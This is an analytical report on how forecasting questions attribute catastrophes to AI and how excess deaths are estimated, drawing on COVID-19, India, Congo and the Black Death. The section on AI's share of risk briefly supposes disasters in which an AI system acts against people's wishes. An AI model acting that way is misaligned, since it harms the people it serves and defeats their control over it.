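| Manifold, Carlini: AI legally or morally at fault | No, if the commanders reviewed the warning properly | No |
| Manifold, blame: AI reported as a primary cause | Yes, with a suitable report | Possibly, with a suitable report |
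| Manifold, rogue AI: unpredictable behaviour | No, if the operators knew that false alarms were likely | No |
| Samotsvety: every category that fits | Counts as AI and as war | Counts as AI and as the type of attack |

Small changes in the facts can reverse some of these verdicts. If the AI system had launched the missiles without human approval, LEAP's rule would be much easier to meet, and the commanders could no longer be blamed under Carlini's. In the misuse case, the $1 billion market could resolve "yes", resolve "no" or be annulled for the same number of deaths, depending on how much of the planning the group left to the AI.

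The famine further complicates LEAP's rule, because a judge might accept that AI directly caused the war but consider the famine an indirect consequence. Deaths directly caused by AI would then be only 3% of humanity, below the 10% threshold. Samotsvety also counts direct deaths, but the war alone would exceed its much lower threshold many times over.

Some questions replace the causal test with a statement from someone in authority. In McCaslin and colleagues' study, a question about AI in nuclear weapons systems can resolve "yes" if a nuclear power has an incident with its weapons and a current or former official states that the government's own AI system caused it. Such a statement is far easier to check than a but-for claim, but it may be wrong, because an official may have reasons to blame software for a human mistake.

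Deciding whether AI caused smaller disasters matters too, because forecasters expect to learn from them. McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters how much the answers to various questions would change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. The most informative of the 23 questions compared was about AI causing large-scale deaths and people responding ineffectively. On average, its answer would resolve about 6.3% of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction, almost twice as much as the next question. Forecasters would learn much less from it if nobody could agree whether AI had caused the deaths.

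### AI's share of total risk

Several panels have forecast both AI catastrophe and catastrophe from any cause. Dividing the AI forecast by the total gives AI's share of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated this share for each LEAP expert. The median share for the century was 67% with rapid AI progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

The next table gives shares from other forecasts, none of which assume a particular speed of progress. Each share is one median divided by another, so it may differ from the share a typical forecaster had in mind.

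| Panel | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters (2022) | 1% | 19% | 24% |
| LEAP experts (2026) | Not available | 48% | 50% |
| AIRO models (2026) | 43% | 71% | 65% |

Tamay's Metaculus question asks for the share directly. After 468 people had answered, the forecast was a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure-mode. This is about half of LEAP's share for 2100. The requirement that the catastrophe result principally from AI may explain part of the gap, but the panels are also very different groups of people.

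A broader attribution rule probably does not explain the increase from the XPT's 24% to LEAP's 50%. If the XPT's but-for rule for extinction also applied to its catastrophe question, it was probably broader than LEAP's "directly caused". That difference would have lowered LEAP's share, so the increase more likely reflects AI progress since 2022 or the choice of forecasters.

The XPT superforecasters seem to have treated the main dangers as mostly separate. In Hadshar's list, their forecasts for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural events add up to 7.98% by 2100, while their independent forecast for a catastrophe from any cause was 9.05%. If they had assigned many catastrophes to two causes, the sum would probably have exceeded the forecast for any cause. However, medians don't have to add up, and the pathogen forecasts came from a separate survey.

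LEAP's experts disagreed about whether it makes sense to separate AI from other causes of catastrophe. Those who saw AI as involved in every route to catastrophe attributed a high share of the risk to it, while those who thought the other main dangers were separate from AI attributed a lower share.

People in these two camps could agree on the probability of every specific disaster. Take the 15% chance that LEAP's experts gave to a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly. Suppose two forecasters both divide it as follows:

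- 4 percentage points for disasters in which an AI system acts against people's wishes.
- 6 points for wars, attacks and pandemics that would not have happened without AI but in which people made the crucial decisions.
- 5 points for disasters that would have happened without AI.

If the total risk of catastrophe is 15%, a forecaster who counts only the AI system's own actions would put the risk of AI catastrophe at 4%, or 27% of the total. One who uses a but-for rule would put it at 10%, or 67% of the total, because the broader rule moves 6 points into the AI category. The total stays at 15% only if those 6 points are removed from war, attacks and pandemics. If they are counted there too, the AI and non-AI categories come to 10% and 11%, which add up to 21%, or 140% of the actual total.

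An even broader rule would count every disaster in which AI was present. If all armies eventually use AI for planning and logistics, AI will have been involved in every war, including wars that would have started without it. The share of wars attributed to AI would then approach 100% even if AI made no war more likely. Some of the experts who called AI "entangled" may have meant only that AI would be present, while others may have meant that it would change the outcome.

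LEAP's two progress scenarios allow a rough check on how much of the increase in AI's share of catastrophe risk, from 30% to 67%, is relabelling. With rapid progress, the experts gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause, leaving 5 points for everything else. With slow progress, they gave AI 2%. If that was about 30% of the total, the total was about 6.7%, leaving 4.7 points for everything else. If the experts had just moved wars and pandemics into the AI category in the rapid scenario, the remainder should have shrunk. It stayed almost the same, so most of the increase in AI's share seems to come from danger they thought rapid progress would add.

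This check combines medians from different answers, so it can't exclude some relabelling. The rapid-progress scenario might have made the experts both more worried about wars and pandemics and more willing to blame AI for them, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Comparing total risk between the scenarios avoids this problem, because the total doesn't depend on which catastrophes a judge would attribute to AI. On these figures, rapid progress would raise the chance of a catastrophe of any kind from about 6.7% to 15%.

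## How excess deaths are estimated and how far the estimates differ

Before a judge can decide whether AI caused a disaster's deaths, someone has to estimate how many people died. Few large disasters have a complete list of the dead, so demographers usually estimate excess deaths, the number above a baseline of expected deaths. This method works even if doctors write the wrong cause on death certificates. COVID-19 is the best test of the method because separate teams estimated the toll for the same two years in almost every country. Their global totals differed by more than 3 million deaths.

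### From death records to a total

An estimate takes four steps:

1. Collect deaths from all causes, by week or month, for the crisis and for several years before it. Correct the figures for deaths that families register late or never.
2. Fit a baseline to the earlier years, allowing for the long-term trend, the seasons and, where the data permit, the population's age structure.
3. Subtract the baseline from the deaths that occurred.
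4. Use a statistical model to fill in the places that have no usable records.

Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, write the excess in country c and month t as

δ(c,t) = Y(c,t) − E(c,t),

where Y is the number of deaths that occurred and E is the number expected. Nobody can observe E, so the excess is uncertain even in a country that records every death.

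Suppose a small country had 100,000 deaths in 2015, and the number rose by 2,000 a year to 108,000 in 2019. In 2020 there was a crisis, and total deaths that year reached 120,000. Using the average of the previous five years as the baseline gives 104,000 expected deaths and an excess of 16,000, while extending the trend gives 110,000 expected deaths and an excess of 10,000. The first estimate is 60% higher, although both use the same recorded deaths. The trend is the better choice if deaths were rising because the population was ageing, and the average may be better if the rise came from a run of bad winters.

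Real baselines can differ by more than that. In 2024 Britain's Office for National Statistics replaced its five-year average with a model that allows for ageing and population growth, which cut its estimate of excess deaths in 2023 from 31,442 to 10,994.

For places without records, the World Health Organization (WHO) team looked for conditions that were associated with high excess mortality in countries with data. These included the reported COVID-19 death rate, the share of tests that came back positive, lockdown measures, temperature, national income and past rates of diabetes and heart disease. The team then used these relationships to predict deaths elsewhere. WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) acknowledges the main weakness of this step, that countries without data may differ systematically from those with it.

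### Three estimates of the COVID-19 toll

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, published its own estimates in 2022. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wang, Paulson and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and quotes a third estimate, by *The Economist*. All three cover 2020 and 2021, though the magazine's stops four days before the end of 2021.

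| Estimate | Excess deaths | 95% interval | Countries with weekly or monthly national data | Excess deaths in India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 14.83 million | 13.23–16.58 million | 100 | 4.74 million |
| IHME | 18.2 million | 17.1–19.6 million | 74, including some territories | 4.07 million |
| *The Economist* | 18.0 million | 12.9–21.0 million | Not available | Not available |

Governments reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths to WHO for the same period, and IHME counted 5.94 million. All three estimates are about three times the reported toll, so the pandemic clearly killed far more people than governments announced.

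The WHO and IHME intervals don't overlap. Each shows how uncertain the total would be if that team's model were right, so it doesn't fully cover the possibility that the model is wrong. *The Economist*'s wider interval contains both the WHO and IHME central estimates.

IHME's estimate of excess deaths is lower than WHO's for India but 40% higher for the rest of the world, at 14.1 million against 10.1 million. Part of the gap comes from Africa, where WHO had monthly national data for only 6 of 47 countries. *The impact of COVID-19 on all-cause mortality and life expectancy* puts the region's reported COVID-19 deaths at about 150,000 by the end of 2021 and cites IHME's estimate of more than 2.1 million excess deaths. WHO's ratio of eight excess deaths to each reported death would give about 1.2 million.

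Good records reduce the disagreement but don't eliminate it. Both teams put Russia's toll at 1.07 million. For the United States, which also had full records, WHO estimated 932,000 and IHME 1.13 million, again with intervals that don't overlap. The difference must come largely from the baseline and the treatment of recent data. IHME combined six baseline models, giving more weight to those that best predicted deaths in periods left out of the fitting. It also dropped the latest weeks of data, because American death records take about 20 weeks to become nearly complete.

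*Lessons learned and lessons missed* covers 40 industrialised countries from February 2020 to February 2021. It estimates 623,100 excess deaths for the United States, with an interval from 521,200 to 750,700. In Sierra Leone, where records are sparse, WHO's modelled estimate of 7,900 had an interval from 480 to 15,700. *High SARS-CoV-2 seroincidence but low excess COVID mortality in Sierra Leone* reports a separate estimate, based on local fieldwork, of 6,900 deaths among people aged 30 and over across three years. Its range was also wide, from 1,500 to 15,000.

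#### Germany and later revisions

WHO's first estimate of Germany's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 was far too high, even though the country's death records are nearly complete. The team had scaled up the deaths for 2016 to 2018 because it thought some were missing, which made deaths appear to dip in 2019. The baseline was a spline, a flexible curve, and it carried the dip forward into 2020 and 2021. Expected deaths therefore came out too low, and the excess was estimated at 195,000. With unadjusted data and a straight-line trend, Msemburi and colleagues got 122,000. The original interval of 161,000 to 229,000 didn't contain the corrected figure. The same kind of correction raised Sweden's estimate from 11,300 to 13,400.

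Global estimates have changed too. *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) describes an earlier version of the WHO model, which gave 14.9 million excess deaths, almost the same as the later 14.83 million. WHO's *World health statistics 2026*, published in May 2026, made a bigger change. It estimates 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020 to 2023 (interval 20.6 to 23.6 million), compared with 7.0 million reported deaths.

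WHO's new estimate for 2021, 10.4 million excess deaths, matches its old one. But more than five years after 2020 ended, WHO had lowered its estimate for that year by about a fifth. It now puts deaths in 2020 at 6.2% above the baseline instead of 8.0%, which implies about 3.5 million excess deaths instead of 4.5 million. Each estimate for 2020 lies outside the other's uncertainty interval.

### The dispute over India

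India accounts for nearly a third of the excess deaths in WHO's original total. WHO had data for only 17 of the country's 36 states and territories, and assumed that their share of national deaths had not changed from before the pandemic. Its interval for India ran from 3.31 million to 6.45 million. The official COVID-19 toll was 481,000, and the Indian government called WHO's estimate flawed, as The Vibes reported in *India health ministry slams WHO's Covid-19 death toll report* (2022). V. K. Paul, a member of the government's policy institute, argued that the newly published count of registered deaths for 2020 made models unnecessary, according to Telangana Today.

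India published its death registrations for 2021 in May 2025. *Will the Government Finally Acknowledge the Scale of India's Covid-19 Tragedy?* (Gupta and Banaji, 2025) reports 7.6 million registered deaths in 2019, 8.1 million in 2020 and 10.2 million in 2021. These figures show a sharp rise in deaths, but the size of the excess still depends on the baseline and on how many deaths went unregistered.

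| Baseline | Share of deaths assumed registered | Excess deaths, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 level | All | About 3.1 million |
| The average of 2018 and 2019 | All | 3.7 million |
| The rise from 2018 to 2019 continues each year | All | 1.0 million |
| The 2019 level | 92% | 3.3 million |
| The 2019 level | 71.6% | 4.3 million |

Scroll.in used the average of 2018 and 2019. The 1.0 million figure follows from Paul's observation that registered deaths had already risen by 690,000 between those two years. If they had kept rising at that pace, most of the apparent excess would have been ordinary growth. The two registration shares come from different official surveys. Gupta and Banaji prefer 71.6%, partly because the survey behind the 92% figure finds fewer deaths in several states than the authorities there registered.

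The continuing-rise baseline is the weakest of the five. Much of the earlier rise probably came from better registration, and registration is unlikely to have kept improving during lockdowns. Gupta and Banaji report that monthly registrations rose and fell with the waves of infection, and that survey data suggest a smaller share of deaths was registered in 2020 than in 2019.

Evidence from outside the registration system also favours a high toll. Kumar, Suraweera and colleagues, in *Cause-specific excess mortality in rural India during the COVID-19 pandemic 2020–2023*, examined monthly reports from about 200,000 rural health facilities. Deaths in these facilities rose from roughly 200,000 to 500,000 a month in the spring of 2021. Extrapolating from eight states with good reporting, the team estimated 2.6 million excess rural deaths in April to June 2021 alone. The extrapolation could be far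 off, but the estimate would have to be more than twice the true figure to fit a national total of 1.0 million for two years.

### Direct, indirect and avoided deaths

An excess-death figure combines several quantities:

excess deaths = direct deaths + indirect deaths − avoided deaths + unrelated deaths.

In the pandemic, direct deaths were those from the infection. Indirect deaths included those of heart patients who avoided crowded hospitals. Lockdowns also prevented some deaths from influenza and traffic accidents, and a few countries had fewer deaths than expected in some periods. Unrelated deaths came from events that coincided with the pandemic. IHME excluded several weeks of data from western Europe because a heatwave had raised mortality in the summer of 2020, and Msemburi and colleagues note that only part of Armenia's excess that year was due to the pandemic, because the country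 was also at war.

The excess-death total doesn't show how large each part is. A disaster that caused 900 million direct and indirect deaths and prevented 100 million others would produce the same excess as one that caused 800 million and prevented none. Only the first toll is above 10% of humanity, so a judge who counts deaths caused would want to know which disaster had occurred.

Estimates of excess deaths also don't show who or what started a crisis. Every estimate of the COVID-19 death toll is equally compatible with a natural origin and a laboratory accident. In the war that follows a false AI warning, the method could show that 12% of humanity had died, but the number would be the same if a human spy had raised the alarm.

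AI may also save lives, so estimates of the excess deaths it causes depend on the baseline. Suppose AI-designed drugs prevent 50 million deaths in the same five years in which an AI-caused disaster kills 850 million people. The excess is 850 million compared with a world that has the drugs but not the disaster, but only 800 million compared with a world without AI, which is below a threshold of 830 million. A question about excess deaths "due to AI" should specify which baseline the judge must use.

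### Tolls estimated without complete records

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017. The official toll stood at 64 for months, mainly because few death certificates mentioned the storm. Nishant Kishore and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households and estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of the year, with a 95% interval from 793 to 8,498. The households had lost 38 members since the storm, and at the previous year's death rate they would have lost about 23. The estimate therefore rested on roughly 15 extra deaths in the sample, each representing some 300 across the island.

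A team at George Washington University instead used death registrations and estimated 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018, with an interval from 2,658 to 3,290. The government adopted the estimate. The team had lowered the number of deaths it expected because about 8% of residents had left the island. Without that adjustment, the same records gave only 1,191 excess deaths. After a global catastrophe, refugee movements could distort national tolls in the same way, but they would cancel out in a worldwide total if every country counted its arrivals.

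#### Congo

The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, ran household surveys during and after the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and estimated 5.4 million excess deaths between August 1998 and April 2007. Most of the dead had died of disease and malnutrition, so the estimate depended heavily on how many such deaths would have happened in peacetime. The last survey found 2.2 deaths per 1,000 people a month, which the organisation compared with a baseline of 1.5, roughly the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

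Critics at the Human Security Report Project, a Canadian research group, argued that Congo had been worse off than its neighbours before the war and that a baseline death rate of 2.0 per 1,000 was more realistic. Using that baseline lowers the excess rate in the last survey from 0.7 to 0.2 per 1,000, and the estimated toll for 2001 to 2007 from 2.8 million to about 900,000. The critics also thought the earliest surveys had not covered a representative sample of the country.

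The demographers André Lambert and Louis Lohlé-Tart used population data that included voter registration to estimate about 200,000 excess deaths in Congo from 1998 to 2004. The aid organisation estimated 3.9 million for the same years. Congo had held no census since 1984, so neither could compare its estimate with a reliable population count.

#### Gaza and Sudan

Researchers have found violent deaths easier to estimate because they need almost no baseline. Michael Spagat and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households in Gaza and estimated 75,200 violent deaths between October 2023 and early January 2025, with an interval from 63,600 to 86,800, plus 8,540 excess deaths from other causes. The health ministry had recorded about 45,800 violent deaths by then, or about three-fifths of the survey's estimate, even though Gaza had lost more than 3% of its population and many of its hospitals no longer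 worked.

In Sudan, far less of the system for recording deaths was working. Maysoon Dahab and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine compared several overlapping lists of people who had died in Khartoum State. They used a method called capture–recapture, in which the fewer names the lists share, the more deaths are probably missing from all of them. They estimated that about 61,000 people died there from all causes in the first 14 months of the war that began in April 2023, and concluded that more than 90% of these deaths had gone unrecorded.

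Local counts can be misleading when researchers apply them to a whole country. Before that war, *Population mortality before and during the COVID-19 epidemic in two Sudanese settings* compared a village with an urban neighbourhood by asking well-informed residents about recent deaths. During the first year of the pandemic, deaths were 447% above normal in the village and 39% above in the neighbourhood. National estimates based on each place alone would have differed widely.

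### Counting after the loss of a tenth of humanity

Death registration is incomplete even in normal times. Before the pandemic, about six in ten deaths worldwide went unregistered, a WHO data director said in a story carried by Michigan Public (2022). According to WHO, about 61 million people died in 2023, and governments reported a cause for about 21 million of them, but the cause was specific enough to be useful for only 12 million. EMJ's *79th World Health Assembly* (2026) quotes a WHO data expert as saying that only 73 of 194 member states regularly produce death data.

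Gaps in death data are worst in poor countries. More than 90% of high-income countries had usable data on deaths from all causes during the pandemic, but no low-income country did. Many countries also submit cause-of-death data late or not at all. By the end of 2025, only 18% of WHO's members had submitted these data for 2024, and 32% had never submitted any.

A disaster that killed 830 million people would damage these systems further. Registrars would die or flee, and families would bury relatives without reporting the deaths. Digital registers would survive only if someone had kept working backups, and a lack of backups might be a particular problem after a cyberattack. The quality of the records would also depend heavily on where people died. A pandemic concentrated in Europe might leave a better record than a smaller famine in central Africa.

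WHO's model for places without data would probably need replacing too. It relied on predictors such as COVID-19 test results, which would be useless after a famine or a collapse of the power supply. Analysts would have to find new predictors while many of the countries that normally supply good data were in crisis.

#### Counting the survivors

If nobody can count the dead, a census of survivors offers another route. Write N₀ for the population before the disaster, N₁ for the population afterwards, B for births in between and D for the ordinary deaths expected. Then

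excess deaths = N₀ + B − N₁ − D.

The method subtracts one population count from another, so small percentage errors in the counts can become a large percentage error in the estimated toll. Suppose the true toll over five years is 830 million, births continue as projected, and each count has an independent error of 2%. The errors are then about 166 million before the disaster and 156 million after it, which combine to about 228 million, or 27% of the toll. With 1% errors in the counts, the combined error is 14% of the toll. If both counts missed the same groups, the estimate would be more accurate because some of the errors would cancel out.

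Analysts who didn't know that births had fallen by a quarter would also mistake about 166 million children who were never born for people who had died. Old censuses add to the uncertainty about the starting population. India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, completed its last census in 2011.

#### Surveys and satellites

Household surveys estimate deaths much more precisely after an enormous disaster than after a hurricane. If a tenth of the population had died, a sample the size of Puerto Rico's, about 9,500 people, would include roughly 950 extra deaths instead of 15. The sampling error would be about ±8% if deaths were spread evenly, or about ±15% if they were heavily clustered. But a household in which everyone died can't answer a survey. If a tenth of the victims lived in such households, an uncorrected survey would miss those deaths. Interviewers would also need safe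 access to the worst-hit areas.

Satellite images can help where interviewers can't go. Emilie Koum Besson and colleagues (2021) counted new graves in images of cemeteries in Aden, Yemen, and estimated about 2,100 excess burials between April and September 2020. The method misses mass graves of unknown depth, cremations and unburied bodies. Satellites can also map houses and night-time lights, but pandemic deaths don't change the number of houses, and power failures also make lights go out.

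Population maps that combine satellite images with census data can be very inaccurate, even in peacetime. Josias Láng-Ritter and colleagues (2025) tested five of them in rural areas that people had left to make way for dams, where resettlement records provided an independent count. The maps undercounted the inhabitants by 53% to 84%.

#### The likely error

No one has measured a disaster of this size with modern methods, so any figure for the error is a rough judgement. Suppose a third of the deaths occur in countries where registers survive and the toll is accurate to within 5%, a third in countries where surveys are accurate to within 15%, and a third in countries where analysts have to rely on models with an error of 50%. The global total is then accurate to within about 18% if the errors are independent, and to within 23% if they all run in the same direction. If two-thirds of the deaths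 instead occur in countries that rely on models, and the rest in countries with surveys, the error could approach 40%.

In a catastrophe that killed 830 million people, errors in the baseline would matter much less than they did for COVID-19. A 5% error in expected deaths for 2020 and 2021 amounts to 5.6 million deaths, or 38% of WHO's original toll. For 2026 to 2030, a 5% error in the UN's projected 329 million ordinary deaths amounts to 16 million, or 2% of the 830 million. A dispute like the one over Congo's peacetime death rate would barely affect the total, and most of the uncertainty would come from missing records.

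A disaster that killed 10% of humanity over five years would be impossible to overlook, because deaths would be about three and a half times the normal number. In the worst year of the pandemic, they were 18% above normal. Even a crude survey could distinguish 830 million excess deaths from 80 million. But an estimate of 830 million with a 20% error would be compatible with any toll from about 660 million to 1 billion, so it couldn't establish whether the toll had reached the 10% threshold.

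## Past mortality crises measured against the thresholds

Historians have estimated the death tolls of plagues, wars and famines for generations, often from records as patchy as those a global catastrophe would leave. Their work helps show whether any known disaster has reached the 10% threshold within five years, and whether people can agree afterwards that one did.

The comparison has to use excess deaths, because ordinary mortality was once very high. With a life expectancy at birth of about 28 years, roughly 12% of the people alive at the start of any five-year period would die during it. If all deaths counted, as they do on a literal reading of LEAP's wording, most of human history would qualify as a catastrophe. Counting a net fall in population gives nearly the same result as counting excess deaths, since births and ordinary deaths were almost equal in most premodern populations.

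### How historians rebuild a death toll

Medieval tax and manorial registers mostly list householders who could afford to pay tax or rent. If a name disappears between one list and the next, the householder probably died, though he may have moved away or become too poor to pay. In *The Black Death*, the historian Benedictow adjusts the death rates calculated from these registers. The taxpaying and rent-paying classes were only about half the population, and mortality among the poor was 5 to 6 percentage points higher, so he adds 2.5 to 3 points. He also allows for deaths in households whose head survived. In the Tuscan countryside, for example, the average household shrank from 4.5 people to 4.

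Suppose a register shows that 45% of householders died. The first correction raises mortality to about 48%, and the second raises it to about 54%. Few registers cover a whole population, so the size of these corrections depends on a handful of unusually complete ones.

Population registers can be far less accurate when a state loses control of its territory. China's registered population fell from about 53 million in 755 to about 17 million in 764, after the An Lushan rebellion. Most historians attribute much of the fall to the collapse of the registration system, as officials lost control of whole provinces and families fled or avoided registration. If the whole fall were counted as deaths, the rebellion would have killed around a sixth of humanity in nine years.

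Church records have other gaps. An article from Asimov Press describes how several English dioceses recorded the replacement of parish priests, which gives a rough idea of mortality during the Black Death. But priests were adult men who visited the dying, and some were replaced because they had resigned or run away. Registers of ordinary burials became common in Europe only in the sixteenth century. They often leave out infants who died before baptism, and they may stop at the height of an epidemic because the clerk died.

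Excavated graves can show what people died of. Scientists have recovered DNA of the plague bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*, from several French cemeteries used between 1348 and 1590. A mass grave shows that deaths came too quickly for normal burial, but archaeologists rarely know what share of the local population is buried in it.

Census comparisons can reveal deaths that registrars missed. Estimates of Japan's toll from the 1918 influenza pandemic based on death records range from 257,000 to 481,000. *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013) instead used population counts for each prefecture and estimated a loss of about 2 million people, or 3.6% to 3.7% of the population. Migration and missing births may account for part of that loss, but a gap of at least fourfold in a country with a working bureaucracy suggests that death records from 1918 should be used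 with caution.

Where no one kept usable records, researchers can look for signs of abandoned farmland. Lakes and bogs preserve pollen in layers, and a fall in cereal pollen followed by a rise in tree pollen suggests that people stopped farming nearby. But researchers can't yet convert a change in pollen into a number of deaths.

### The 1918 influenza

Two widely cited estimates of the 1918 influenza toll differ by a factor of three to six. Johnson and Mueller (2002), in *Updating the Accounts*, compiled country figures from other researchers and estimated about 50 million deaths, though they thought the true toll might be twice that. Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget (2018), in *Reassessing the Global Mortality Burden of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, estimated 17.4 million deaths. World population was about 1.9 billion, so the estimates range from 0.9% to 5.3% of humanity.

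Spreeuwenberg and colleagues used deaths from all causes in 14 countries that together had about a fifth of the world's population. They compared 1918 and 1919 with the surrounding years, corrected for the war and the long-term trend in mortality, and applied the average excess to the whole world. The result depends on the baseline. Their medium, low and high scenarios give 16.5 million, 18.3 million and 23.8 million deaths, and the 1% threshold, at 19 million, falls between the last two. (The medium scenario gives the lowest toll because of how the team chose its reference years.)

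India is the main source of disagreement. Its excess mortality was far above that of the other 13 countries, and Spreeuwenberg and colleagues doubt that influenza caused all of it. Deaths in India were already well above normal in the first eight months of 1918, before the deadliest wave arrived, and they rose among small children and the old as well as among the young adults this influenza typically killed. Famine or other diseases may have caused many of these deaths. The team argues that the global toll could have exceeded 25 million only if many other countries had India's unusual pattern.

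Johnson and Mueller's estimate of 50 million deaths also has weaknesses. Their totals for Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe add up to only 32 to 42 million, so the estimate seems to include an allowance for unrecorded deaths. Some local figures are hard to believe. They list 250,000 deaths in Cameroon beside a 1921 population of 561,000, which would mean that influenza killed almost half the country, but it is more likely that the population was undercounted.

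Even so, 17.4 million looks too low. *Mortality From the Influenza Pandemic of 1918–1919* (Chandra, Kuljanin and Wray, 2012) uses Indian census data to estimate at most 13.88 million deaths in the districts it covers, compared with 17.21 million under older assumptions. Adding Johnson and Mueller's figures for Europe, Africa, Indonesia and the United States to the lower estimate gives 20.7 million, without counting any deaths in China, Japan or Latin America. A calculation by the economist Robert Barro and colleagues, quoted on the economics site VoxEU, gives death rates of 1.38% in 1918, 0.49% in 1919 and 0.16% in 1920, or 2.0% in total. The pandemic therefore probably killed more than 1% of humanity, but it killed far less than 10%.

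### The Second World War and the Chinese famine

Most estimates of deaths in the Second World War fall between 60 and 85 million, or 2.6% to 3.7% of a world population of about 2.3 billion. The largest uncertainty is in China, where the war began in 1937 and no one registered deaths for much of the population. If nine-tenths of the deaths occurred between 1941 and 1945, then 2.3% to 3.3% of humanity died in the war's worst five years.

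The Soviet Union's losses are better documented, and they illustrate the three ways of counting. The demographers Evgeny Andreev, Leonid Darsky and Tatiana Kharkova estimated that 196.7 million people lived there when Germany invaded in June 1941. By the end of 1945, 37.2 million of them were no longer in the population. About 11.9 million would have died in peacetime, and there were another 1.3 million excess deaths among children born during the war, so the excess was 26.6 million, or 13.5% of the starting population. Counting all deaths among the original population gives 18.9%, and the net fall in population was 13.3%.

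The Soviet Union passed a 10% threshold within five years on all three readings. Its excess deaths alone also exceeded 1% of the world's population, so the war passes a 1% global threshold regardless of the uncertain Chinese figures.

The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 is a much closer case. Estimates range from about 15 million deaths to 45 million or more, and 1% of the world's population at the time was 30 million. In 1984, Basil Ashton and colleagues estimated almost exactly 30 million deaths, using three censuses and a large fertility survey to work out how many people should have been alive. They also estimated that about 33 million births were lost or postponed.

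Calculations based on registered deaths tend to give lower tolls, because many famine deaths went unregistered. At the upper end, Frank Dikötter used Communist Party archives to argue that at least 45 million people died. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda objected that Dikötter's assumed normal death rate, about 10 per 1,000 people a year, was implausibly low for a country as poor as China, which would make his toll too high. Someone judging a 1% question would have to settle this dispute.

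### The Black Death

The Black Death is the best candidate for a disaster that killed 10% of humanity within five years. Benedictow estimates that it killed 60% of Europe's 80 million people between 1346 and 1353, or about 50 million. In a later chapter, *How Many People Died in the Black Death?* (2023), he describes about 300 local studies, up from 190 in his first edition, and calls 60% a cautious estimate. But he acknowledges that only England has enough evidence for a sound national rate, and only for the countryside.

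Other estimates are lower. According to Asimov Press, the historian John Aberth estimates that 51% to 58% of Europe's population died. The economists Remi Jedwab, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama calculated an average of 38.75% for Western Europe from data on more than a hundred cities.

Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, tested whether the plague killed about half the population everywhere. They collected 1,634 pollen samples from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 present-day countries, grouped the sites into 21 regions, and compared the century before the plague with the century after. If half of all farm workers had died, cereal growing should have shrunk sharply.

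Farming declined in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy. In much of central and eastern Europe, Ireland and Iberia, it held steady or grew. The team checked its method against payments of Peter's pence, a tax owed to the pope, in Sweden and Poland. The tax records and the pollen both point to decline in Sweden and growth in Poland. Comparing only the 25 years on either side of the plague gave the same direction of change for cereals in 16 of 19 regions.

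These results are strong evidence against uniform mortality of 50% or 60%, but weaker evidence that the plague spared a region. The samples are 58 years apart on average, so they also reflect later plagues and migration. Poland was clearing new land at the time, which might hide the loss of a fifth of the population. The study has no regional results for the Low Countries or for central and northern England, where the Black Death is well studied, because too few sites had suitable data. Aberth, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Black Death Wasn’t as Deadly as Previously Thought, Research Suggests*, doubts that the plague could have missed large areas of a continent so closely connected by trade and travel.

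The two sides also disagree about how cities bias the written evidence. Izdebski and colleagues argue that many of the best sources come from crowded towns, where mortality may have been higher than in the countryside, so applying urban rates to everyone would overstate the toll. Benedictow thinks plague killed a larger share of people in the countryside because it spread through rats and their fleas, in which case urban rates would understate the toll.

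#### Deaths outside Europe and the size of the world

Even a firm European death toll would not establish whether the Black Death killed 10% of humanity. Estimates of world population in the early fourteenth century range from about 360 to 443 million, so the threshold is between 36 and 44 million deaths. Some of the 50 million deaths Benedictow estimates also fell outside the worst five years, because plague reached the steppe in 1346 and Moscow only in 1353.

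The table assumes that 90% of the deaths came within five years. The lowest European figure is based on a scenario in which half of Europe lost 50% of its people and the other half lost 10%, which would fit a very uneven epidemic. The middle figure applies the estimate for Western Europe to the whole continent.

| Mortality in Europe | Deaths outside Europe | Share of humanity in five years, if world population was 360 million | If it was 443 million |
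|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 6.0% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 10 million | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| 38.75% | None | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 38.75% | 10 million | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| 60% | None | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| 60% | 10 million | 14.5% | 11.8% |

If the plague killed 60% of Europeans, as Benedictow estimates, and no one elsewhere, it meets the 10% threshold for a world population of 360 million but narrowly misses it for 443 million. If it killed 38.75% of Europeans, whether it meets the threshold depends on both the world's population and the number of deaths outside Europe.

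Plague reached Alexandria in 1347 and spread through the Middle East and North Africa. The historian Michael Dols thought around a third of the people of Egypt and Syria died. Ten million deaths outside Europe is therefore plausible, but Benedictow reports that no one has found suitable sources for measuring mortality in the Muslim countries the plague struck. Researchers have often filled such gaps with European death rates, but Izdebski and colleagues' results undermine this practice even within Europe.

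Asia matters most because it held well over half of humanity. China's population fell steeply during the fourteenth century, but civil war, floods and famine also killed people, and historians disagree about how much plague contributed. If plague had killed 10% of Asia's population, it would have added about 25 million deaths, enough to pass the threshold in nearly every row of the table.

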